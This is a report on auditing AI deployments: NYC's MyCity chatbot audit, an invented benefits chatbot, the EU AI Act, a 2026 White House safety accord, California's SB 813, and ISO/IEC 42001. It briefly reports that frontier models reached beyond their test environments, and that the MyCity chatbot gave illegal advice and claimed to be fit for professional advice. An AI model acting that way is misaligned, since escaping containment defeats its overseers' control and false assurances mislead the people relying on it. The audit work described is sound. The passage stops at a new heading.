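# How Standards Bodies Can Define and Audit Aligned AI Deployment

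## What it means to audit an AI system in use

An audit is an independent, evidence-based check of whether an organisation, process or product meets requirements set beforehand. Accountants have audited company books for generations, and hospitals, schools and public agencies rely on audits too. AI audits are much newer. They matter more now because ordinary institutions use AI systems to deal directly with the public, often to answer questions that trained staff used to answer.

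A deployment is an AI system in use in a particular setting, together with its instructions, data sources, tools, users and human staff. The developer builds the AI model or system, and the deployer makes it available to the public. Before anyone can check whether a deployment is acceptable, somebody has to write down what acceptable means. This is often done by a standards body, an organisation that writes requirements for others to adopt. The standards body need not do the checking itself.

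### New York City's business chatbot

In autumn 2023 New York City launched a chatbot for business owners as part of MyCity, a project to put city services on one website. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages." Reporters tested it the following spring. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) describes its errors about basic law. Its answers stated that businesses could take workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The first two are illegal in the city, and the third is illegal except in rare circumstances.

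The city kept the chatbot online and added a warning not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. When a reporter then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes.

New York City's chatbot stayed up for almost two more years. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at about half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). A spokesperson said a member of the mayor's transition team had seen the press coverage and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money.

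The city still uses AI elsewhere, including for search in the app for 311, its information and complaints service (Donnelly, *The 311 app has AI now. It kinda sucks*, 2026). A city law passed in 2025 requires a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the tools that agencies use and handle complaints about them. The office was due by June 2026. The city had budgeted $1.4 million for six staff, but in July there was no sign of the office, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

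### The parts of an audit

The reporters showed that the chatbot gave illegal advice, but they did not check it against an agreed set of requirements. The NYC Comptroller, whose office audits city agencies, came closer to doing so in the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), which appeared five weeks before the chatbot went offline. The report covers the whole MyCity project, and its pages on the chatbot contain the five things any audit needs.

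The Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), the agency in charge, claimed that the chatbot's answers were more than 95% accurate, week after week. A condition, which auditors call a criterion, is one requirement stated precisely enough that an auditor can find it met or not met. The Comptroller's staff took their conditions from city policies and also consulted guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The evidence included OTI's weekly reports, user feedback and the auditors' own questions to the chatbot. The Comptroller's office, which had neither built nor run the system, concluded that the chatbot did not consistently provide accurate answers.

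The 95% figure shows why a claim needs checking even when the numbers behind it are real. OTI had divided by a count of "user prompts recorded", not by the number of questions users had asked. When divided by questions asked, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. The gap was even wider on complaints, with OTI putting negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses and the auditors putting it at 71%. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, but only 70 people rated an answer, and 50 of those gave a thumbs down, which is consistent with both figures. OTI's percentage treats everyone who didn't rate an answer as satisfied. The auditors' percentage could overstate dissatisfaction if unhappy users are more likely to rate answers.

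The auditors also asked the chatbot whether a restaurant could leave its trash five feet from the property line. It first replied that it had no information on that, but gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question word for word. These tests show that the chatbot was inconsistent, but they do not measure its error rate, and the auditors cautioned that their results could not be generalized to all of the system's answers.

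Evidence was the hardest thing for the auditors to get. When they recommended structured testing for flaws, OTI replied that it already did this and supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The summary had too little detail for the auditors to tell whether anyone had looked for wrong or inconsistent answers.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of an AI system to undergo independent assessment against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. Auditability depends on things such as documentation, logs, traceable data and access for the auditor. The paper distinguishes it from transparency, which means that information about the system is available, and from explainability, which means that people can follow how the system reaches its outputs. Both help an auditor, but neither is necessary. An auditor can ask a thousand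 questions of a chatbot whose inner workings nobody understands and check the answers against the law. Transparency is also not sufficient, because an agency might publish an excellent description of its chatbot but keep no record of what the chatbot told people last month.

### Benchmarks, red-teaming and impact assessments

People often use "audit" for benchmarks, red-team exercises and impact assessments, which produce something else. A benchmark scores systems on a fixed set of tasks so that people can compare them, but somebody still has to decide what score is good enough for a given use. In a red-team exercise, testers try to make a system fail and list the failures they find. A short list may only mean that they did not try very hard. An impact assessment covers whom a system could affect and how badly. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024),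 the work of a group of academics, companies and nonprofits, gives the example of a system that decides who receives a loan.

An auditor can use all three as evidence. The exercise becomes an audit when someone independent compares the evidence with conditions and reaches a verdict.

*Assessing AI* (Bogen 2025), a survey for the US civil-liberties nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, traces much of the confusion to unclear goals. Bogen's main example is red-teaming. Some organisations use it to discover unforeseen harms, which requires a wide range of testers working under few restrictions. Others use it to test whether a particular safeguard holds, which requires specialists and a set protocol. Bogen arranges assessments along a spectrum by how narrow their question is. The right-hand column of the table below adds hypothetical examples for a city chatbot.

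| Scope | What the assessor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Looks for harms of any kind, without a fixed list | Residents and caseworkers use the chatbot freely and report whatever goes wrong |
| Structured | Works through a defined set of harms | Staff check the chatbot against each entry in a published list of risks |
| Focused | Investigates one harm, or one procedural requirement | Researchers study whether people with limited English get worse answers |
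| Specific | Measures one harm against a defined metric or requirement | An auditor counts wrong answers to a fixed set of questions and compares the total with a limit |

Most outcomes of an audit, such as a certificate or an order to fix something, require work at the specific end of this spectrum. Bogen agrees that specific findings are good at prompting action, but she warns against pursuing them at the expense of broader inquiry. For example, an auditor who tested the MyCity chatbot only on licences and permits could have passed it without learning what it told landlords about vouchers. Exploratory work has to come first, so that the audit's conditions cover the failures that matter.

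### Who does the checking

Bogen's second scale is independence, which varies separately from the first. For example, a company can run a very precise test on its own system, and an outsider can explore a system without a fixed plan.

Auditors usually sort audits into three levels of independence, which appear in *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In a first-party audit, an organisation checks itself. In a second-party audit, a customer or another outside body with an interest checks a supplier. In a third-party audit, the auditor did not build or buy the system and does not run it. ISO puts certification and statutory audits in this group. OTI's own testing of the chatbot was a first-party check. If OTI had examined a vendor's work before paying for it, that would have been a second-party check. The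 Comptroller's audit, which the city charter authorises, was a third-party audit.

Self-certification, in which a company declares that it meets a standard or commitment, is a first-party check. Insiders who carry out such checks can see the code, logs and complaints, and can fix a problem the same week. But Verma and colleagues point out that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because organisations carry them out in different ways and rarely share the results.

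Certification is a third party's written confirmation that the conditions are met. Three separate organisations normally take part. A standards body writes the standard. A certifier checks a product or organisation against it and issues the certificate. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service or the Standards Council of Canada, checks that the certifier is competent. Recent US laws and bills add a variant in which government approves or licenses the outside assessor, called an independent verification organization (IVO).

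Readers of certificates often confuse these roles. According to ISO's *Conformity assessment* page, ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, so no company is "certified by ISO", even if it advertises itself that way. Readers can also easily read too much into accreditation, which is a judgement about the certifier. The accreditation body may never have looked at the AI system itself.

### Process, model and deployment

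An auditor can examine how an organisation runs its AI work, how a model performs, or how a deployment behaves. A good result on one does not imply a good result on the others, so a certificate can be sound without covering what its reader wants to know.

The first kind of audit uses management-system standards, which cover how an organisation runs its processes, such as who approves a release and who reviews complaints. ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-known one for AI. The Comptroller's audit contains findings of this sort. OTI had paid a contractor $2.5 million for work that was to include project plans and a roadmap, but it could not show the auditors that the contractor had delivered them. That is a serious management failure, but a shopkeeper cannot learn from it whether the chatbot's answer about cash was right. An agency could also follow every procedure and still launch a chatbot that gets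 the law wrong.

An audit of the model examines what the underlying AI can do and how it tends to fail across many uses. This is valuable, particularly for identifying dangers that would be present in every product built on the model. But a general test of a language model is unlikely to include a question about whether a New York restaurant may refuse cash. Even if it did, the deployed chatbot might answer differently from the model tested alone, because the deployer has given it instructions and documents to draw on.

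Only an audit of the deployment covers what residents receive, but it also goes out of date the fastest. In March 2025 the city extended the MyCity chatbot from business questions to general city services, which brought in new users and new subjects. Any earlier approval would have applied to a different deployment, even if the model had stayed the same. An approval therefore needs an operating envelope, meaning the uses, users, tools, permissions and settings it covers. A material change is one large enough to require a new check.

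### Why "be helpful and fair" is not enough

An aligned deployment serves its users and the public as its role requires, and stays within the limits set for that role. Whether a behavior is acceptable therefore depends heavily on the role. For example, a chatbot may do well to invent a landlord when helping someone write fiction, but doing so when giving housing advice would be a serious failure.

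An auditor cannot do much with an organisation's promise that its chatbot will be helpful and fair. Two competent auditors could read the same hundred conversations and disagree about whether the chatbot was helpful, because the promise doesn't specify which questions count, what a helpful answer has to contain, or how many bad answers are too many. "Fair" is just as vague, and people also disagree about what fairness requires. The Schwartz Reisman Institute group found this gap in early drafts of AI management standards, some of which deliberately left the core meaning of "responsible" AI unspecified.

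Laws can also be too vague to audit against. In October 2026, New York City proposed a rule that would require companies using automated customer service to provide help in a "reasonable and timely manner" (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). A court can interpret that phrase case by case, but an auditor who has to pass or fail a system before anyone complains needs a time limit in seconds or minutes.

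The MyCity auditors judged the chatbot's speed against city policy, which required an average page response under three seconds, with 90% of responses arriving in under five. The second figure is a threshold, the measured result at which a condition counts as met. For 311 questions, OTI's own tests showed a 90th-percentile response time of between 12.4 and 16.2 seconds, and the auditors recorded a failure. OTI objected that its tests involved "complex" transactions, for which the limit was 50 seconds. The same results would pass under that limit, so the condition also has to specify what the threshold applies to, and the parties have to agree on that before the test.

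Auditors can narrow fairness in a similar way, to a small part that they can measure. The NYC Comptroller's staff found that the chatbot gave no useful answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but gave a detailed one when they put the words in a more usual order. They worried that this would hurt people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language. An auditor could check whether the chatbot answers questions in imperfect English correctly about as often as the same questions in standard English.

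### An invented benefits chatbot

Many people who deal with a city government cannot call a lawyer or an accountant, as the business owners who used MyCity often could. To see what is at stake for them, suppose that a city's social services department runs a chatbot that answers residents' questions about housing and food benefits. A vendor built it on a large developer's language model. It draws its answers from the department's web pages and rulebooks, and it can pass a conversation to a caseworker during office hours. It explains who may qualify, which documents to bring, when forms are due and how to appeal, but it does not decide who receives a benefit.

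The people who use this invented chatbot include parents short of money for food, tenants behind on rent, older people, and people who write in a second language or on a cheap phone late at night. If it wrongly tells a mother that her part-time job disqualifies her, she may not apply for food assistance her family is entitled to. A tenant given the wrong deadline could lose the chance to appeal, and perhaps the apartment. An overly generous answer also does harm if someone turns down other help while waiting for a benefit that never comes. Residents may also type in details about their health, immigration status or family that they would not want anyone to keep.

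Many of these errors would leave no trace. When a caseworker refuses an application, the applicant has a file and a decision to challenge. A resident who reads a wrong answer and gives up has neither, and the department sees only that one fewer person applied.

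## Choosing who writes, checks and enforces the conditions

In the hypothetical case, the department and its vendor both want the chatbot to give correct answers, but neither has much reason to look for residents who gave up after a wrong one. Someone else therefore has to decide what the chatbot must do, check that it does it, and impose consequences when it doesn't.

Governments, companies and private assessors can divide these jobs in different ways. In a regulator-led arrangement, lawmakers set the duties and a public authority enforces them. In an industry-led one, companies write their own commitments and choose who checks them. In a mixed scheme, government approves private assessors, who check the companies. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) also describes proposals for a single testing organisation, government approval before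 release, and outside assessors who work inside AI companies. It warns that a badly designed scheme could miss the most serious risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

### Regulator-led: the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets extensive requirements for "high-risk" systems. These systems include AI for listed uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The requirements, which include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, are stated only in general terms. Article 15, for example, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy".

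Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies, to write them. Expert committees draft each standard, and the national members vote on it. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider (the Act's word for roughly what this report calls a developer) that follows the standard then gains a "presumption of conformity" under Article 40. This means that authorities treat its system as meeting the duties the standard covers, unless they find evidence that it does not. Using the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use it must show that its own method satisfies the law.

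The Act leaves the checking of most high-risk systems to their providers. Under Article 43, providers assess their own systems for most of the listed uses, including public benefits, then sign a declaration and put the CE mark on the system. Outside assessors, known as notified bodies, mainly assess biometric systems and products that already needed an outside check, such as many medical devices. Even in biometrics, a provider that has fully applied the official standards can often choose to assess itself. Rules and penalties are therefore regulator-led, although the check is often first-party.

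If the invented benefits chatbot ran in a European city, it might not count as high-risk. The Act's list covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for benefits, but this chatbot only explains the rules. If the vendor added a feature that asked residents about their income and told them whether they qualified, the system would probably be on the list, and the vendor would have to meet the high-risk duties. The vendor could still assess its own compliance.

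The European standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the first public consultation on a draft, which covered quality management, began only in October 2025. A month later the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk AI, largely because companies had no standards to follow. The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

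The best argument for a regulator is that it can bind companies that would never adopt a standard voluntarily. Under the EU AI Act, a company that breaks the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities can also order a system off the market. The people who set the duties answer to voters, which matters when they are deciding how many wrong answers a benefits office may give.

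Critics object that law moves too slowly for a technology that changes every few months. A regulator that relies on a committee to set its pass marks can't move much faster than the committee. On paper, the Act's duties don't depend on the standards, because a company can comply without them and Article 41 lets the Commission write its own specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver. But the EU still postponed the duties when the standards weren't ready.

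Large general-purpose models come under a separate part of the Act. A code of practice for their developers sets out when these models need an independent assessment, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. There may be too few assessors to do this work. The European think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to support a market for outside assessment with grants and competitions, and to consider expanding governments' own testing capacity.

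### Industry-led: company frameworks and the White House accord

Many large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish such a framework and comply with it. The law specifies the topics a framework must cover, but the developer writes most of the conditions.

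In this arrangement, the developer decides what role outside assessors play. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says an outsider can test a model by a different method to check the developer's safety conclusions, or can supply expertise or extra staff during a busy period of testing. The second kind of help is useful, but an assessor who designs tests on the developer's behalf is closer to a contractor than to an auditor.

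On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page accord on AI safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains that the title uses Trump's preferred term for AI, which he ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day. Companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable ones, commit to four "layers of controls and audits":

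- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that the models do not hack into systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

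Under the accord's external layer, assessors check whether the controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so if it designed its monitoring to catch only the crudest misuse, an honest assessor could find that the monitoring worked as designed. The accord gives assessors no minimum standard for judging the design itself.

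The accord also has no rules on who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could both keep the commitment with assessments of very different quality. For example, a firm might help design a company's controls and then pass them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on who may do this work could bring her firm business. The accord's text supports her criticism, though.

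The accord sets no penalty, and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the same day that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

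The argument for leaving this to companies is that they know more about their models and can act faster. Their staff can examine a model long before the public can use it, and can act on what they find without waiting for a legislature. The accord offers some support for this argument, because its language on hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, some only weeks old, that models had reached beyond their test environments. The European committees, by contrast, took more than two years to get a first draft to public consultation.

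A company can abandon a voluntary commitment when it becomes expensive. The signatories say they will carry out the controls whether or not the law requires them, and that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, according to the text reproduced in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). This would be more reassuring if the commitments were precise enough for an outsider to tell when a company had broken one.

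At least one signatory had already asked for specific measures that the accord leaves out. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory, aviation-style safety testing of frontier models, with power to block or reverse a release. The same month Anthropic published a proposal under which assessors could have no financial interest in the developer, would see unredacted risk reports, would work with the company's most capable models, and would be largely free to publish their disagreements.

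### The idea behind mixed schemes

Mixed schemes try to combine public authority with private expertise. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed an influential version in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Government would set the outcomes, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and leave the methods to licensed private regulators. Companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. Government would supervise the regulators and revoke the licences of those that failed to achieve the outcomes.

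Competition among private regulators is meant to produce better and cheaper ways of checking AI than a government office would find alone. It could also produce lenient checks, because a company that must buy oversight has an incentive to choose an easy regulator. Clark and Hadfield propose that government monitor the results and revoke the licences of lenient regulators.

That answer depends on results that government can see. It works fairly well for car crashes but much less well for the hypothetical benefits chatbot, whose errors may leave no trace. Someone would have to measure those errors, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) cautions that AI evaluations often don't measure what their designers want them to.

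### California's SB 813, clause by clause

California adopted a weaker version of the mixed approach. Governor Gavin Newsom signed State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organizations, championed the bill as its outside sponsor. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its main deadline is a year later. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed text, which adds five short sections to the state's Government Code.

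Section 8898 defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated for its expertise in assessing the risks of AI. It defines a "covered AI audit" narrowly, as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an organisation needs in order to comply with state law. An auditor could therefore find that a benefits agency reviews complaints properly even if nobody has checked the chatbot's answers.

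**Designation (section 8898.1).** By 1 January 2028 the agency must decide how auditors apply to become IVOs, what criteria they have to meet, and how they can lose the status. Applicants must describe their qualifications and propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods for measuring AI systems. In setting the criteria, the agency must consider existing standards and whether an applicant has expert staff, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Grounds for losing the status include false statements, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

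**Payment (also section 8898.1).** An IVO may take money from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, but may not accept terms that tie the payment, or its size, to the result. This rules out a bonus for a pass, though an IVO that hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to please the company.

Section 8898.2 requires the agency to convene working groups to help identify standards and develop the criteria. These groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency has to consult consumer, labour and civil society groups only "as appropriate", and nobody has to invite people who depend on the systems, such as benefit applicants.

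**Reporting (section 8898.3).** Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises its standards and methods and describes changes to its governance and funding that affect its independence. An IVO may redact details for reasons such as trade secrecy or cybersecurity, but it must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the originals for five years. The section does not require IVOs to report how many systems they examined or how many failed.

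Section 8898.4 limits the law's effect. No company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or run AI in California. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable, and the law is not a state endorsement of any AI system. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that someone performed an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

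### The legal protection that California dropped

An early version of SB 813 would have given audits far more weight in court. According to the official summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These organisations would have certified AI models and applications, and withdrawn certificates from those that didn't meet their requirements. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care.

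The presumption was rebuttable, so a developer could still have lost. But someone who sues for negligence normally has to show a lack of reasonable care, and a certificate would have made that harder. The injured person would have needed evidence to rebut the presumption, and much of that evidence would have been on the developer's computers.

Supporters of such a presumption see it as a fair trade. Certification costs money and may expose embarrassing faults, so a company needs a reason to volunteer for it. *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, finds that demand for independent assurance falls short of its value. Developers would also like to know in advance how much care is enough, because courts judge them only after someone has been hurt.

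The objection to it is that a private organisation could end up deciding what counts as reasonable care. Under the early bill, that organisation would have set the certification requirements, and a court would have started from the assumption that a developer it certified had been careful. The Attorney General's minimum requirements and conflict-of-interest rules would have been the main protection against a lenient certifier. If they failed, injured people would have borne the losses. The Center for Democracy and Technology has this danger in mind when it warns of schemes that protect companies more than people. A certificate for a model might also not cover the deployment that caused the harm.

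The opponents have the better argument while methods for testing AI are unsettled. A presumption makes sense once certificates reliably distinguish careful developers from careless ones, which no one has yet shown AI certificates can do. The signed wording lets a court consider an audit without having to defer to it. A careful company should benefit from a thorough audit but might gain little from a narrow one.

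Legislators made other large changes, and by June 2026 the bill proposed a seven-member state commission that would write two sets of standards, one for compliance with state law and a tougher one for best practice. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, records the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that seven people could not master every field in which companies use AI. The Chamber praised established standards organisations, which convene thousands of experts "over many years". The EU has found that taking so long is also a drawback.

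The final law drops both the commission and the two sets of standards. This answered the Chamber's complaint about expertise but left the state without a body to write the conditions. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, supported the June version because California would set the outcomes and independent experts would verify them. Under the signed law, the state mostly sets criteria for the experts instead.

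What remains of SB 813 can still be useful. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the law as voluntary and flexible, and says California needed it because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to act. The failure of earlier bills is a better argument for it. California legislators considered audit requirements for frontier models, health care AI and companion chatbots, but had enacted none of them by July 2026. Business groups argued that the state had no agreed audit procedures and no framework for holding auditors to account. The Assembly committee's staff concluded that this gap was the main obstacle, more than any lack of interest in audits. SB 813 begins to fill the gap. A later law could require companies to use the auditors designated under SB 813, but until then a company that expects to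 fail an audit can choose not to hire an auditor.

### Bills that go further

McNerney originally paired SB 813 with AB 1405, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that would create a state registry of AI auditors. The June version of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 also became law, but the signed version has no such condition. AB 1405 was pending in the Senate Appropriations Committee at the time of the July hearing.

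Illinois's legislature chose compulsory audits when it passed SB 315 in May 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signalled that he would sign the bill, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported. It covers companies that develop large frontier models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have complied. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls, disclose conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. State officials can read the full report, and the public gets a summary.

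The Illinois bill is much firmer than the White House accord, but the developer still writes an important part of what the auditor checks. If the developer commits to little in its framework, it can comply by doing little, as long as the framework covers the required topics. The bill also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but the Californian business groups were right that AI auditors do not yet have a comprehensive set. A standards body that wrote good standards for AI auditors could considerably influence what the Illinois audits find.

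U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Under the draft, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, set their qualifications and discipline those that break the rules. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year. The IVO would check compliance with the Act and judge whether the developer's own framework was adequate, so it could find the framework too weak even if its controls worked as intended. The Center could refer problems to the Attorney General. The draft is closer to Clark and Hadfield's proposal than SB 813 is, because companies would have to buy the oversight and government would see the results.

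Both measures concern a few very large developers, so neither would make anyone check the answers of a city's benefits chatbot, even if the chatbot ran on one of those developers' models. Laws that do require audits of ordinary deployments can also cover too little. The Center for Democracy and Technology considers New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools an example.

### Comparing the arrangements

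The table compares the three arrangements through one example of each.

| | Regulator-led (EU AI Act, high-risk systems) | Industry-led (White House accord) | Mixed (California SB 813) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the conditions | Lawmakers set duties, and CEN and CENELEC write the technical standards | Each company | Assessors propose methods, and the state sets criteria for assessors |
| Who checks | Usually the provider, with outside bodies for some systems | An internal team and an outside assessor | A state-designated assessor, if anyone hires one |
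| Who pays | The provider | Not specified, but presumably the company | Often the company under assessment, on terms that do not depend on the result |
| What a failure costs | Fines or removal from the market | Reputation | No direct penalty, though a court may consider the audit |
| How fast the rules can change | Years | As fast as the company likes | Methods can change quickly, and the state reviews its criteria regularly |

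The arrangement with the heaviest penalties relies mostly on self-assessment, and the two that call for outside assessors attach no penalty to a bad result. This is partly because different bodies can handle checking and enforcement. A government can impose fines without knowing how to test a chatbot, and a skilled assessor may have no power to make anyone act on the findings.

An independent standards body can contribute to any of the three. It cannot fine anyone, but it can work out what a good benefits chatbot must do in more detail than a legislature would, and it doesn't need the vendor's permission to do so. In California, the agency must consider existing standards when it writes its criteria, and future IVOs could include the body's conditions in the methods they propose. The standards body still has to pay for its work and decide whom to listen to. If AI companies provide most of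 the money and most of the committee members, its conditions may closely resemble the companies' own.

The city in the invented case could enforce the conditions through its contract with the vendor. It could state the conditions in the contract, require an outside assessor to check before launch that the chatbot meets them, and withhold payment or switch the chatbot off if it doesn't. The city would not need a new AI law, and it could change the conditions each time it renewed the contract.

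The contract would bind the vendor but not the department, which writes the web pages the chatbot uses and decides how many caseworkers are available. The department might also be reluctant to switch off a service that saves it money. The assessor should therefore report to an office outside the department, such as a city comptroller, and that office should have the power to suspend the chatbot. Legal aid lawyers, caseworkers and benefit recipients should help write the conditions, because they know which wrong answers cause people to lose food or housing.

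## Starting from existing standards and finding what they leave unchecked

The lawyers, caseworkers and benefit recipients who write conditions for the hypothetical benefits chatbot could start from the standards for AI systems that several organisations already publish. Firms also sell audits against these standards. Before the group borrows a requirement, it should ask what an auditor would have to examine to decide whether a vendor meets it.

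Auditors often check documents. If a standard requires a policy on accuracy, they ask for the policy and read it. In other cases they look for a control, which is a safeguard or procedure meant to reduce a risk, such as a link to the source under each of a chatbot's answers. A test of behaviour means asking the chatbot questions and checking its answers. The vendor in the invented case could have a well-written policy and a working source link, and only a test of behaviour would reveal that its chatbot told parents with part-time jobs that they could not get food assistance.

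An audit that checks documents about a test can easily be mistaken for one that checks the test itself. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, from an industry nonprofit that writes security guidance, lists steps for auditing companies that build applications with AI. The auditor inspects risk assessments and audit plans, checks that someone has matched the assessments to other security standards, and makes sure that independent audits happen at least once every 12 months. The one step on red-teaming is to "look for records" of it, so an auditor could complete all of these steps without typing a question into the application.

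Reviewing test records makes sense because auditors can't repeat every test a company has run, and a detailed record of a well-designed test is useful evidence. But the record has to include a result, and somebody has to decide whether that result is good enough.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard, in December 2023. Its main requirements are in Clauses 4 to 10. The right-hand column below shows what an auditor might ask the vendor of the invented chatbot to produce.

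| Clause | What the organisation must do | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide what the management system covers and whose needs matter | A scope statement that names the chatbot |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | The policy, with an executive's signature |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks and effects on people, choose controls and set objectives | A risk register and an impact assessment |
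| 7. Support | Provide resources, skilled staff and documentation | Training records |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the planned assessments and controls | Completed assessments and release approvals |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Decide what to measure, measure it, and hold internal audits and management reviews | Accuracy figures and minutes of meetings |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and deal with their causes | A log of problems and fixes |

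Annex A adds a reference list of 38 controls under nine headings, including data, the life cycle of AI systems, information for users, and relations with suppliers. An organisation does not have to adopt all of them. It compares the list with its own risk assessment, then writes a statement of applicability, which records the controls it considers necessary and why it included or left out each one. The auditor uses this statement to decide what to check. Two certified companies can therefore have different controls, and a customer who sees only their certificates may not know how they differ.

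Some of the controls in ISO/IEC 42001 relate closely to the chatbot's behaviour. One requires the organisation to define how it will verify and validate an AI system and which criteria it will use. Others cover monitoring after launch and event logs. But the standard sets no pass mark for an AI system's behaviour, and the organisation chooses what to measure and how good a result has to be.

A certified organisation can run a bad chatbot. Suppose the vendor lists wrong answers about eligibility as a risk, has its own staff write 50 test questions, and sets a target of 85% correct. The chatbot gets 44 right, or 88%. A manager approves the release, and the minutes record the decision. An ISO auditor could find a documented risk, a test, a criterion and an approval, even though the chatbot got about one question in eight wrong. The questions might also be easier than the ones residents ask.

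The improvement clause might not help much either, because it works only when an organisation learns of a failure. If residents who gave up never complain, the vendor's log could show no serious problems for a year.

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard for the whole organisation and recommends a separate assessment for particular AI systems. Schellman sells both kinds of audit, but its description of ISO/IEC 42001 is accurate. ISO/IEC 42006, which covers the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, does not add a limit on wrong answers.

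ISO/IEC 42001 is still useful to a city. With a working management system, the agency behind New York's MyCity chatbot should have been able to give the Comptroller's auditors its test questions, the results and the name of whoever approved them, instead of a one-page summary. A city could reasonably require vendors to be certified, as long as it does not treat the certificate as evidence about a chatbot's answers.

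### ForHumanity's audit criteria

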